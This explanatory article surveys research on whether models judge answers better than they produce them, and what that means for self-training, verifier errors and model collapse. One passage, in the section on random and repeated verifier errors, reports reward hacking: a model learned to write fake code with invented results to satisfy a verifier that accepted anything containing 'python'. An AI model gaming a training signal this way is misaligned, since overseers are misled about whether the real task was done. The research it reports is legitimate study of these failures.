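# Discriminator-generator gaps and whether synthetic data can keep producing harder and better training examples

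## What the gap is and how it could produce training data

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or word fragment. It gets its abilities from training on very large amounts of text, most of it written by people. Good human examples are scarce, especially for difficult work such as advanced mathematics, so developers also train models on synthetic data, which are examples that a model or another program produced. A model that trains on its own output sees only things it could already write. One possible reason this still helps is that a model may be better at judging answers than at producing them, just as most people can check a finished crossword faster than they can fill in an empty one. Researchers call this difference the discriminator-generator gap or the generation-verification gap. A model with this gap could write many answers and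 train on the ones it judges good.

The generator is the model that produces answers. The verifier is whatever scores or accepts them. It can be the same model given a different instruction, another model, a vote among the answers, a program, or a proof checker.

### One turn of the loop

1. The generator writes many answers to each problem in a set. Its choice of words is partly random, so the answers differ.
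2. The verifier gives each answer a score, or just a yes or a no.
3. The developer keeps the best answers, or gives the better ones more weight.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the selected ones.
5. The retrained model becomes the generator, and the process starts again.

Step 4 usually takes one of two forms. The first is fine-tuning, in which the developer continues the model's training on a chosen set of examples, raising the probability of similar text. Drawing many answers, fine-tuning on those the verifier accepts, and discarding the rest is called rejection sampling. The second form is reinforcement learning, which also uses the bad answers. The model writes a group of answers to a problem, each answer gets a numerical reward, and the update raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that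 scored below it.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, described both forms with one formula. If a model f gives answer y to problem x with probability f(y | x), the selected data follow a new distribution:

new probability of y ∝ f(y | x) × w(verifier's score for y)

In rejection sampling, the weight w is 1 if the score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. In a common kind of reinforcement learning, which penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, w is exp(score/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. A small β puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring answers.

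### The definition

Write Q(f) for the average true quality of model f's answers, for instance the share that are correct. Song and colleagues define the gap between a generator f and a verifier g as

gap(f, g) = Q(f reweighted by g) − Q(f)

The gap is the quality after selection minus the quality before. Q is true quality, and the verifier's score is only a stand-in for it, so measuring the gap requires problems with known answers, even though running the loop does not.

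A generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, and its few remaining mistakes are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which they calculate by dividing the gain on each problem by the difference between current and best possible quality, then averaging over problems.

They name three conditions for a round to improve the model. The outputs have to vary in quality, because selecting from a hundred copies of one answer gains nothing. The verification has to be informative, and the gap measures how informative it is. The retrained model has to reproduce the selected distribution faithfully. If retraining loses at most ε in quality, the new model beats the old one by at least the gap minus ε.

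Comparing the model before and after training mixes in other effects, although it seems simpler. In some runs, accuracy rose by more than the gap because the retrained model had learned to put its answer in the format the test required.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, is a standard measure of how often selection has a correct answer to choose from. A model that solves a problem on 10% of independent attempts has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of about 65%. A training loop may raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k, which means the model has become more reliable on average but has lost some of its rare correct answers.

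### A worked example

Suppose a model samples 100 solutions to a mathematics problem, and 40 are correct. A verifier passes 90% of the correct solutions (its true-positive rate, TPR) and 30% of the wrong ones (its false-positive rate, FPR). It keeps 36 correct and 18 wrong solutions, which raises accuracy from 40% to 36/54, or 67%. The gap is this increase of 27 percentage points out of a possible 60, a relative gap of 0.44.

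In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call this difference the verifier gain. They tested whether the calculated gain predicts the measured gain for 144 pairings of a solving model with a verifying model, letting the solver try again until the verifier accepted its answer, up to ten times. The calculated gain tracked the measured gain, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

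Suppose retraining copies the selected mix exactly, so the second round starts at 67%. If the verifier's mistakes are random each time, then out of every 100 solutions it passes 60 of the 67 correct ones and 10 of the 33 wrong ones, and accuracy rises to 86%. Each round triples the odds of a correct answer, because the verifier passes 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. But if the verifier always passes the same wrong solutions and always rejects the same correct ones, then after the first round the model writes only the kinds of solution that the verifier passes. The second round filters out nothing, and accuracy stays at 67%.

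| Accuracy | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh errors each round | 40% | 67% | 86% | 95% |
| The same errors every time | 40% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The second row is a simple case of saturation, when further rounds bring no gain because the gap has shrunk to about zero.

For a starting accuracy p, a little algebra gives the gain from one round of filtering:

gain = p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR) / (share of answers accepted)

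As long as the model produces both right and wrong answers, whether filtering raises or lowers accuracy depends only on TPR − FPR, which is called Youden's J. The verifier above has J = 0.6. If its two rates were swapped, J would be −0.6 and filtering would lower accuracy from 40% to 18%. A verifier that accepts everything, or accepts answers at random, has J = 0 and leaves accuracy unchanged on average.

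The sign of J determines whether filtering raises or lowers accuracy, but J doesn't determine by how much. A strict verifier that passes 10% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones has a J of only 0.09, yet filtering with it raises accuracy from 40% to 87%, because the gain depends on the ratio of the two rates. It also discards about 95% of the samples.

### Random errors and repeated errors

In reinforcement learning, J also affects how fast a solver learns. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models a solver as a set of competing ways to answer each problem, some right and some wrong. In the model, the wrong ones disappear when J is positive, drift when it is zero and dominate when it is negative. Training with a verifier whose J is 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one to reach the same result. The paper's experiments on Python programming,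 with artificial errors added to the rewards, showed the same turning point at zero.

That result assumes random errors, like the first row of the table. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and corrupted the verifier in several ways. Random errors delayed learning but barely affected final performance. A verifier that also accepted answers close to the true value did more harm. By about step 50, it accepted nearly every wrong answer the model gave, so almost every answer earned the full reward and learning stalled. The verifier's rule had not changed, but its J on the model's new outputs had fallen to about zero, as in the second row of the table. J therefore depends on the generator as well as the verifier, so a value measured before training can become outdated.

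Repeated errors can also do more damage than the table shows. In another run, the verifier accepted anything containing the word "python". The model learned to write fake code with an invented result instead of doing the sum, and its true accuracy fell to nearly zero. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and came to a similar view, that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. Real verifiers probably fall somewhere between the two rows. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with real software tests that accepted some faulty programs. These programs did not become more common during training, but in two of three model families they did not disappear, at least over the length of training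 studied.

### Is checking easier than finding?

Sudoku shows why people expect a gap. You can check a completed grid by going through the rows, columns and boxes once and looking for repeats, but to solve an unsolved one you may have to try and abandon many partial solutions. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can also solve quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Sudoku, generalized to grids of any size, is among the hardest problems in NP.

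Most researchers expect that P and NP differ, but nobody had proved it as of late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). That same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that the field had considered VP ≠ VNP a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

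Even with a proof of P ≠ NP, a developer would not know whether a given model can improve itself. The proof would apply to the hardest cases of a problem as its size grows without limit, but an ordinary 9×9 sudoku has a fixed size, and simple programs solve it in a fraction of a second. The proof would also be about the best possible algorithm, while a trained model has only the procedures it learned in training. A model may not have learned an easy way to check answers even when one exists. Most of the models that Song and colleagues tested could not improve by grading their own answers, even on 4×4 sudoku.

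Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) pressed this objection hardest, in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They argued that if a model works by something like approximate retrieval of what it has read, the computational complexity of a task should have little effect on how well the model performs it. They had GPT-4 propose solutions to arithmetic puzzles, graph-colouring problems and planning problems, criticise them and try again. In almost all of these domains the results got worse, in good part because the model rejected correct solutions. When a reliable program did the checking, results improved substantially, and most of the improvement remained when the program gave no feedback and GPT-4 tried again until something passed. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the experiment is poor evidence about what current models can check, but the argument does not depend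 on the experiment.

Being good at checking answers also doesn't guarantee that a model will produce any worth selecting. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a model with one billion parameters to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. When shown a true cycle and a false one for a new network, it picked the true one 99% of the time. It never produced a correct cycle, even for networks it had trained on. The model was far better at judging than producing, but the gap as Song and colleagues define it is zero, because with p = 0 the filter has no correct answers to keep.

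A gap can also exist where computational complexity plays no part. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish computational gaps, such as the one for sudoku, from factual gaps and from aesthetic gaps, where a model prefers better prose than it can write. To study factual gaps, they fine-tuned eight models on sentences stating invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could recall it unprompted, because recognising a name takes less exposure than recalling it. Enough further training usually closed the gap.

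Finding an answer is sometimes easier than checking one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual intuition, that checking is easier, fits problems with a single correct answer. As the number of correct answers grows, producing one gets easier, while checking may require judging borderline cases. The paper compares this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge may still be hard to trace. In an extreme case, anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will.

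### Better answers and harder problems

So far the set of problems has stayed fixed, and the loop has only improved the answers. A positive gap does not by itself mean that a loop can also supply harder problems.

A model needs harder problems as it improves because the formula for the gain contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate, the share of the model's attempts at a problem that succeed. In Rad and colleagues' theory, with a perfect verifier, learning on a problem is fastest at a solve rate of 50%. At 95% it is about a twelfth as fast, and at exactly 0% or 100% it stops. Successful training therefore raises solve rates until the problems have little left to teach. The theory treats each problem in isolation, so it leaves out the possibility that practice on easier problems makes a harder one solvable. Steady progress depends on that kind of transfer.

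Harder problems also require a better verifier. The verifier in the worked example raises the share of correct answers from 40% to 67%. On a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, the same verifier raises that share to just under 3%. For 90% of the training data to be correct at that solve rate, a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers could accept only about one in every thousand wrong answers.

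In some systems, a proposer model invents problems and a solver model answers them. The proposer has to produce problems that the solver sometimes gets right. A low solve rate alone is a bad guide to which problems are useful, because the solver also fails every time on problems that contain a mistake or have no solution.

A 2022 exchange on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI and rationality, anticipated much of this. In *Bootstrapping Language Models*, the pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2022) imagined a model that invents prompts for short stories, writes the stories and trains on them. harsimony expected little improvement unless the stories were filtered. Later work found that repeated training on model output can instead cause model collapse, a loss of quality and variety. With filtering, harsimony wrote, "The quality of the filter determines the upper-bound of performance", because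 the model stops improving once the filter rates all the stories equally good.

The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that this was "a narrow way to look at it" and that the better question is where new information comes from. A small model can get much better at translating into French by training on a larger model's translations, though these contain little information about French. On Gwern's account, the small model already had the ability, and the training taught it which of its many behaviors to use. Gwern thought the same of training a model on the majority vote among its own answers, and called this kind of gain a trick that works only once. The Go programs AlphaGo and MuZero were different, because a computer can generate new information about Go indefinitely by playing games under its rules.

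harsimony answered that self-play has a filter too, namely the opponent. Against random moves a learner soon wins every game and stops improving. Against a superhuman player it loses every game and never starts. An equal opponent separates slightly better play from slightly worse. Gwern objected that this holds only for learners that look at nothing but the final result. A learner that copies a superhuman opponent's moves gets about 80 excellent examples from every game it loses. And a program that uses its games against a random player just to work out the rules can then practise against itself and become superhuman.

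The worked example supports harsimony's claim that the filter's quality sets a limit, provided the filter repeats the same errors. A filter with the same error rates sets no such limit if it makes fresh errors each time, so "quality" has to mean more than accuracy. On self-play, the two disagreed less than it seemed. An equal opponent keeps the solve rate near 50%, where learning is fastest, and improves exactly as fast as the learner does. The rules of Go determine the winner correctly however strong the players become.

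Short stories have no such rules. To get the same effect with a language model, a developer needs a source of suitably hard problems and a way to judge answers that stays reliable as the problems get harder. The judgement can come from an external check that does not depend on the model being trained, such as running a program or checking a formal proof. In a closed loop, the model itself produces every label, score and correction.

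## Measurements of the gap in language models

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI made an early attempt to measure the gap in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They wanted models to help people find mistakes in work that is hard to check, which raised the question of how well a model can find mistakes in its own work. They credit Alex Gray with coining the name "generator-discriminator gap".

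The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. The researchers fine-tuned five models of different strengths on examples from human labelers. Each model learned to write a summary (generating), to answer yes or no when asked whether a summary has a flaw (discriminating), and to describe a flaw in words (critiquing). Because each model learned all three jobs together, a difference in how well it did them could not come from comparing two differently trained models.

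They put the jobs on one scale by using best-of-N selection with N = 2. The model wrote two answers to the same question, and they kept the one the discriminator rated less likely to be flawed. The improvement over a single random answer measured how well the model discriminated. To measure critiquing, they had the model write a critique of each answer. A person judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and they kept the answer with the less serious flaw. They compared answers to the same question because a discriminator can get many yes-or-no verdicts right just by recognising hard questions, where most answers are flawed.

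They repeated the comparison on four tasks that a program can mark: adding six-digit numbers, putting words in alphabetical order, answering multiple-choice reading questions from a test called RACE, and solving 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Selecting answers with either the discriminator or the critiques beat choosing at random, except where a model could not do the task at all. The discriminator selected better than the critiques on summaries and 3-SAT, but worse on addition and RACE.

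On summaries, the discriminator's lead over critiquing stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge about flaws that they do not put into their critiques. This result is probably not an artefact of the method, because the comparison favoured critiquing. A person threw out invalid critiques, but nobody corrected the discriminator. However, a discriminator can also be right for reasons that would make no sense as a critique. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise a labeler's writing style and have learned that this person's summaries often contain flaws. A filter that relies on such clues could stop working when the generator's style changes.

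The opposite failure also occurs. In examples from *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a language model grading students' mathematics identified the key error in its critique of an answer but still gave the answer too high a score. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Filtering answers to mathematics problems

The OpenAI models had learned to judge from human labels. Song and colleagues measured how well models judge their own answers without that training. They used base models, which are trained only to continue text, from the Qwen-1.5, Qwen-2 and Qwen-2.5 (Alibaba), Llama-2, Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 (Meta), and Yi-1.5 (01.AI) families. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

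Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and judged each answer once. The problems were 1,320 grade-school word problems from a test called GSM8K and 5,000 competition problems from a test called MATH. Song and colleagues tried several ways of asking for a judgement:

- **Multiple choice.** The prompt asks whether the solution is correct or incorrect. The score is the probability that the model gives to the word "Correct".
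- **Reasoning, then a verdict.** The model justifies its judgement in up to 50 words and ends with "correct" or "incorrect".
- **Reasoning, then a score.** The model does the same but ends with a score from 1 to 10.
- **Tournament.** The model compares answers in pairs, and the winners go on to the next round.

The table gives the results for Qwen-1.5 on GSM8K when the model reasoned and then gave a verdict.

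| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy before filtering | Gap (percentage points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.3% | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| 1.8 | 32.8% | 1.6 | 4.5% |
| 4 | 50.2% | 2.4 | 8.2% |
| 7 | 53.2% | 4.1 | 14.1% |
| 14 | 63.9% | 1.8 | 7.8% |
| 32 | 70.3% | 3.1 | 15.3% |
| 72 | 74.6% | 3.6 | 21.8% |

These gaps are small. The largest model here gained less than four points of accuracy, compared with 27 from the hypothetical verifier in the worked example.

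The absolute gap shows no clear trend with model size. The relative gap tends to grow with the computation used in pretraining, and Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises linearly with the logarithm of that computation. They found this trend only with some ways of judging, such as the 1-to-10 score, and its slope differed between model families. Their full results also include exceptions, such as Qwen-1.5 with a score cut-off of 8, where the 7-billion-parameter model had a smaller relative gap (5.5%) than the 4-billion-parameter model (6.9%).

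The trend was also weaker in models that developers had trained further as assistants. Song and colleagues did not find it in the assistant versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5, although the three Llama-2 assistants did follow it. Nearly all the models people use have had this further training, so the trend is a weak guide to how well these models would judge their own work.

**Small models.** Song and colleagues report that the smallest models had no gap under nearly every judging method, even though they solved some of the problems. They found the same in two older families, Pythia and OPT, and suggest that a model needs a minimum ability to follow instructions and reason before it can improve itself. In the full results, small models gained almost nothing from written judgements, and their gains from multiple-choice judging were unreliable. For the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2, multiple-choice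 judging raised accuracy by between 3 and 5 points at three of the four cut-offs but lowered it by 6.6 points at the other.

**The wording of the judgement.** Multiple choice also failed for some larger models. It lowered the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5's score by up to 5.6 points, although the model gained from every method in which it wrote out its reasoning. The scores from different methods agreed only weakly, so combining them helped. The largest Qwen-2 gained at most 2.5 points from any one of three methods, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. The measured gap therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and another prompt may show a larger gap for the same model.

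**Repeated verdicts.** In a smaller experiment, Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models judge each answer 64 times. On most answers, the larger models gave nearly the same verdict every time, so asking again would rarely correct a mistake. This matches the row of the worked example in which the verifier repeats its errors.

### Using a different model as the verifier

When a model judges its own answers, switching models changes both the generator and the verifier. To separate the two effects, Song and colleagues had every Llama-2 model judge the answers of every other Llama-2 model, and did the same within Qwen-2. The gap grew with the size of the verifier when the generator was held fixed. It shrank when the same verifier judged a larger generator, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to detect. When a small model judged a large one's answers, filtering them did not always help.

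This is another reason to expect a fixed verifier to become less useful as the generator improves. However, the experiment compared separate models instead of following one model through training, so it does not measure how quickly this would happen.

### Repeated rounds

Song and colleagues also ran the whole loop on four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models reasoned about each of their GSM8K answers, gave a verdict, and trained on the answers they had accepted. The gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds. It did not last longer in larger models, and replacing rejection sampling with a form of reinforcement learning did not prevent the decline. With multiple-choice judging, the gap was close to zero after one round. On MATH, it took about four rounds to fall that far.

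For the 7-billion model, they also tracked pass@k. It rose for small k and fell for large k.

To find the cause, they repeated the loop with other verifiers. Pass@k at large k did not fall when they filtered with the true answers, but it still fell when the 72-billion-parameter model did the filtering. So in this case, training on its own output did not by itself reduce the range of problems the model could solve. The range shrank because the verifier accepted some wrong answers, and on some questions the model settled on one of them. The stronger verifier did not prevent this because it still made mistakes.

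### Sudoku and trivia

If the cost of computation determined the gap, sudoku should show a larger one than school mathematics. Song and colleagues tested this on 288 puzzles of size 4×4, with the models reasoning in writing both to solve and to check. Only a few of the largest models gained more than about a point:

| Model | Accuracy before filtering | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2, 72 billion | 8.8% | 25.8% |
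| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 1.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen-1.5, 72 billion | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Where filtering worked, it multiplied accuracy, which it never did on mathematics. But the last row shows that size was not enough, since a model as large as Llama-3.1 lost half of its small score. Song and colleagues suggest that the models' initial training included many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking sudoku. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

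For trivia they expected no gap, because someone who has never learned the answer to a question has no way to check a proposed answer either. They tested this on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. The Qwen-2 models answered between 7% and 41% correctly, and filtering changed this by less than one percentage point. No model in any family gained a full point, and some lost one or two.

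However, the models judged trivia answers only by multiple choice, which was the least stable method on mathematics. The result shows that this kind of filtering did not help, but the models may still have had further information about the facts.

### Facts that a model has partly learned

An experiment by Davidson and colleagues using invented facts shows that models can have such information about facts they have only partly learned. The researchers trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 facts, with ten sentences for each. After every pass through the sentences, they asked each model open questions and proposed right and wrong answers for it to accept or reject. They averaged its accuracy on the right answers with its accuracy on the wrong ones, so a model guessing at random would score 50%.

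Verification improved before recall in all eight models, and in Phi-4 Mini, one of the smaller ones, recall never reached the same level. The training loss, the usual measure of how well a model predicts its training text, fell steadily throughout, with no visible change when the gap opened or closed.

The gap could also reopen with further training. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on about a thousand unrelated factual sentences, recall of the invented facts collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and then levelled off. In another experiment, they replaced the answers in the original sentences with new ones. The models gave the new answers to open questions. When asked to verify answers, however, they accepted both the new and the old ones, so a filter built on such a model would let outdated answers through.

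To see whether the same thing happens with real facts, researchers tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models, which newer versions have since replaced. The questions were about S&P 500 closing values, professional basketball scores, and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. People write a lot about the stock market, less about any one basketball game, and very little about old lottery draws. The models could neither recall nor verify the least documented facts. They could verify more of the somewhat better documented facts than they could recall, and they could both recall and verify the best documented ones. For basketball games around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of altered ones.

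#### Does this overturn the earlier result?

Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because the models they tested had already learned the facts well. That can't be the whole explanation, because even the best Qwen-2 model got most of the questions wrong. A mixture of well-known and almost unknown facts, with few in between, would also produce an average gap near zero, as would a judging method that missed what the models knew. Neither paper's results distinguish between these explanations.

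Song and colleagues measured how much a model gains by filtering its own answers. Davidson and colleagues measured how well a model judges answers that someone else supplies, and did not test selection among its own. If GPT 5.4's error rates in judging basketball scores also held for its own answers, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. They may well not hold, because Davidson and colleagues made the wrong scores by changing the true ones at random. A model's own wrong answers are ones it already finds likely, so it may accept them more often.

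Their raw figures also need care because the reported gap is verification accuracy minus recall accuracy, and guessing alone scores 50% on verification. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest version, has a reported gap of 39 points because it recalled none of the facts and verified 39% correctly, which is worse than guessing.

The newer paper shows that checking a fact can add something to recalling it, but it gives less reason to think that a model could improve its recall by filtering its answers. Early in training on invented facts, verification was well above chance while recall was near zero, so a filter would have had almost no correct answers to keep. Filtering could help most with facts that a model sometimes recalls but verifies more reliably. Longer reasoning did not raise recall in GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3. In the GPT models, it made verification more lenient, so they accepted more true statements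 and more false ones.

### When models produce better than they judge

Some researchers have argued that the gap is often reversed, with models better at generating answers than at judging them. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models learn to produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, reading comprehension and summarisation. In one version of each task, the model wrote an answer and crowd workers judged whether it was acceptable. In the other, the model had to pick the right answer from several candidates.

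On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one of the models did better than people at writing answers and worse than people at picking the right one, and on 7 sets both models did. On one summarisation task, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. The models also made mistakes about their own writing. GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spent years sketching designs for a house, and then answered that they had sketched only one design.

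This claim is about how models compare with people, and it is compatible with a positive gap. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly but has only a 70% chance of judging an answer correctly, whether that answer is right or wrong. The model is better at answering than at judging, but filtering out the answers it judges wrong would still raise its accuracy to about 95%, because this discards 70% of the wrong answers and only 30% of the right ones. However, Song and colleagues found that filtering lowered accuracy in some cases, including the 14-billion Qwen-1.5 with multiple-choice judging and Llama-3 on sudoku.

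The mismatch between producing and judging has not disappeared in the several generations of models since GPT-4. *TrussTutor-Bench* (October 2026) tested 13 models as tutors on 200 engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up bridges and roofs. The models that solved the most problems were not necessarily the most reliable judges of students' work. This comparison is between models, so it doesn't measure whether any one of them could improve by filtering its own solutions.

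Within a single model, the abilities to solve problems and to judge solutions are more closely linked. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) tested two models on two sets of problems. Both models were much better at finding the earliest wrong step in a solution when they had solved that problem correctly themselves. Difficulty may explain some of this, since a hard problem is harder both to solve and to check. Whatever the cause, the link makes self-training harder, because a model's judgement is weakest on the problems where it most needs to improve.

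For some other tasks, producing a right answer may already be easier than recognizing one. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at how researchers explain unexpected behavior in language models, such as answering an English question in Russian. In at least 60% of attempts, a model given only a description of the behavior named the cause that researchers had found in three guesses or fewer. The paper predicts that a leading model will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to reach an approximately correct explanation. Better selection would then help more than better guessing, provided someone finds a way to tell which guess is right.

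### What one measurement predicts about another task

A model's skill as a judge does not show how well it can build a verifier, even for a single task. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models a list of words and a rule, such as containing a double letter. The models either judged the words one at a time or listed all the words that fit. The researchers scored both with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises wrong inclusions and omissions. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model tested, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing.

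The difference was larger in programming. The models judged whether programs were correct with an F1 of 0.74 to 0.90, but the software tests they wrote accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, because the tests included requirements that the task didn't specify. These models answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason, the difference on word lists disappeared, but its software tests did not improve. A developer who wants to use model-written tests as a verifier therefore has to evaluate the tests themselves. Chen and colleagues found that discarding any set of tests that rejected a program known to be correct was an effective safeguard. In most cases, the remaining tests rejected at most 5% of correct programs, but only 5% to 39% of the test sets remained.

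Across tasks, the computational difficulty of finding and checking an answer poorly predicts the size of the gap, as the sudoku results show. The generator's accuracy is also a poor predictor. Song and colleagues found no positive correlation between accuracy and the gap on GSM8K.

Some findings carry over from one model to another on the same task. On GSM8K, the best cut-off for each way of judging was the same for most models, so a developer could find it with a small model and apply it to a large one. Song and colleagues warn against using the same cut-off on a different task. They also leave open how to predict whether a model can improve itself on a task that nobody has measured.

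That problem is hardest in creative writing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that the gap should be especially large there, because a writer has to search for something both new and good, while a reader only has to recognise it. The argument is informal, and the paper does not measure the gap. Measuring it would require a standard of quality independent of the model's own taste, which for a short story usually means asking people to judge it.

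## Training on model output with no filter and with an imperfect one

Without a verifier, a model in the loop would train on everything it writes. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues studied this case in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024; preprint 2023) and called the result model collapse.

They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or word fragments) and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, had it write another, and so on.

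The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. A perplexity of 34 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Later models, trained only on generated text, still learned part of the task but lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" in the paper's words. When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the loss was minor.

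The text changed more than these averages suggest. Continuing a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about church architecture, with some wrong facts. The fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Language models often repeat themselves, so the researchers tried penalising repetition, and perplexity doubled.

### Why rare cases disappear

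Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, when a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, when its output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data. Both can happen even when the model isn't faulty.

If a model copies the word frequencies of a million-word text exactly and then writes a million words at random from them, a word that occurred once in the original has a 37% chance of not appearing in the new text. For a word that occurred three times, the chance is 5%. A model trained on the new text gives any missing word a probability of zero, so the word can never return. If this cycle continues long enough, only one word is left. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found that the time before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text.

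The same thing happens if you draw ten numbers from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a standard deviation of 1, estimate the mean and variance from them, draw ten new numbers from the estimated curve, and repeat. The table gives the typical standard deviation (the geometric mean over many runs).

| Numbers per generation | After 10 generations | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
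| 10 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

The spread shrinks even though each variance estimate is right on average, because the errors multiply. An estimate that is 50% too low followed by one that is 50% too high leaves 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the original variance. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit because the mean also drifts. Larger samples only slow the shrinkage, and Suresh and colleagues found that the number of generations it takes is roughly proportional to the sample size.

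The proof assumes that each generation trains only on the previous generation's output and that the sample size stays fixed. Real models can also have errors because they are unable to represent the data, as when a single bell curve has to fit a distribution with two peaks, or because training doesn't find the best fit. The OPT-125m experiment also generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations. This probably removed some rare text before sampling error had any effect.

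### Keeping the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) questioned the assumption that new data replace old data. They argued that in practice, both human and synthetic text accumulate in training sets.

The researchers trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new dataset of the same size, and a fresh model then trained either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. Error on stories like the originals rose with every generation when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when stories accumulated. The size of the training set explained only part of the difference, because performance still declined, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the old stories with a synthetic set that grew each generation. GPT-3.5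 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so keeping the original data protected the models even though people hadn't written it.

To explain the result, they analysed linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns its weights from T real examples. It then labels the same inputs, with random noise of variance σ² added, and the next model learns from those labels. The first model's expected error is

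E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

Earlier work had shown that the error after n generations is n × E₁ if each dataset replaces the last. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that if datasets accumulate, it is

E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The data from generation i make up 1/i of the training set when they are added, so their noise shifts the weights by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error.

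| Error as a multiple of E₁ | 1 generation | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace, same size | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Replace with a growing synthetic set | 1 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Accumulate | 1 | 1.46 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The bound holds only if the original examples stay in the training set. Even then, every later model in this theory is worse than the first, by up to 64%.

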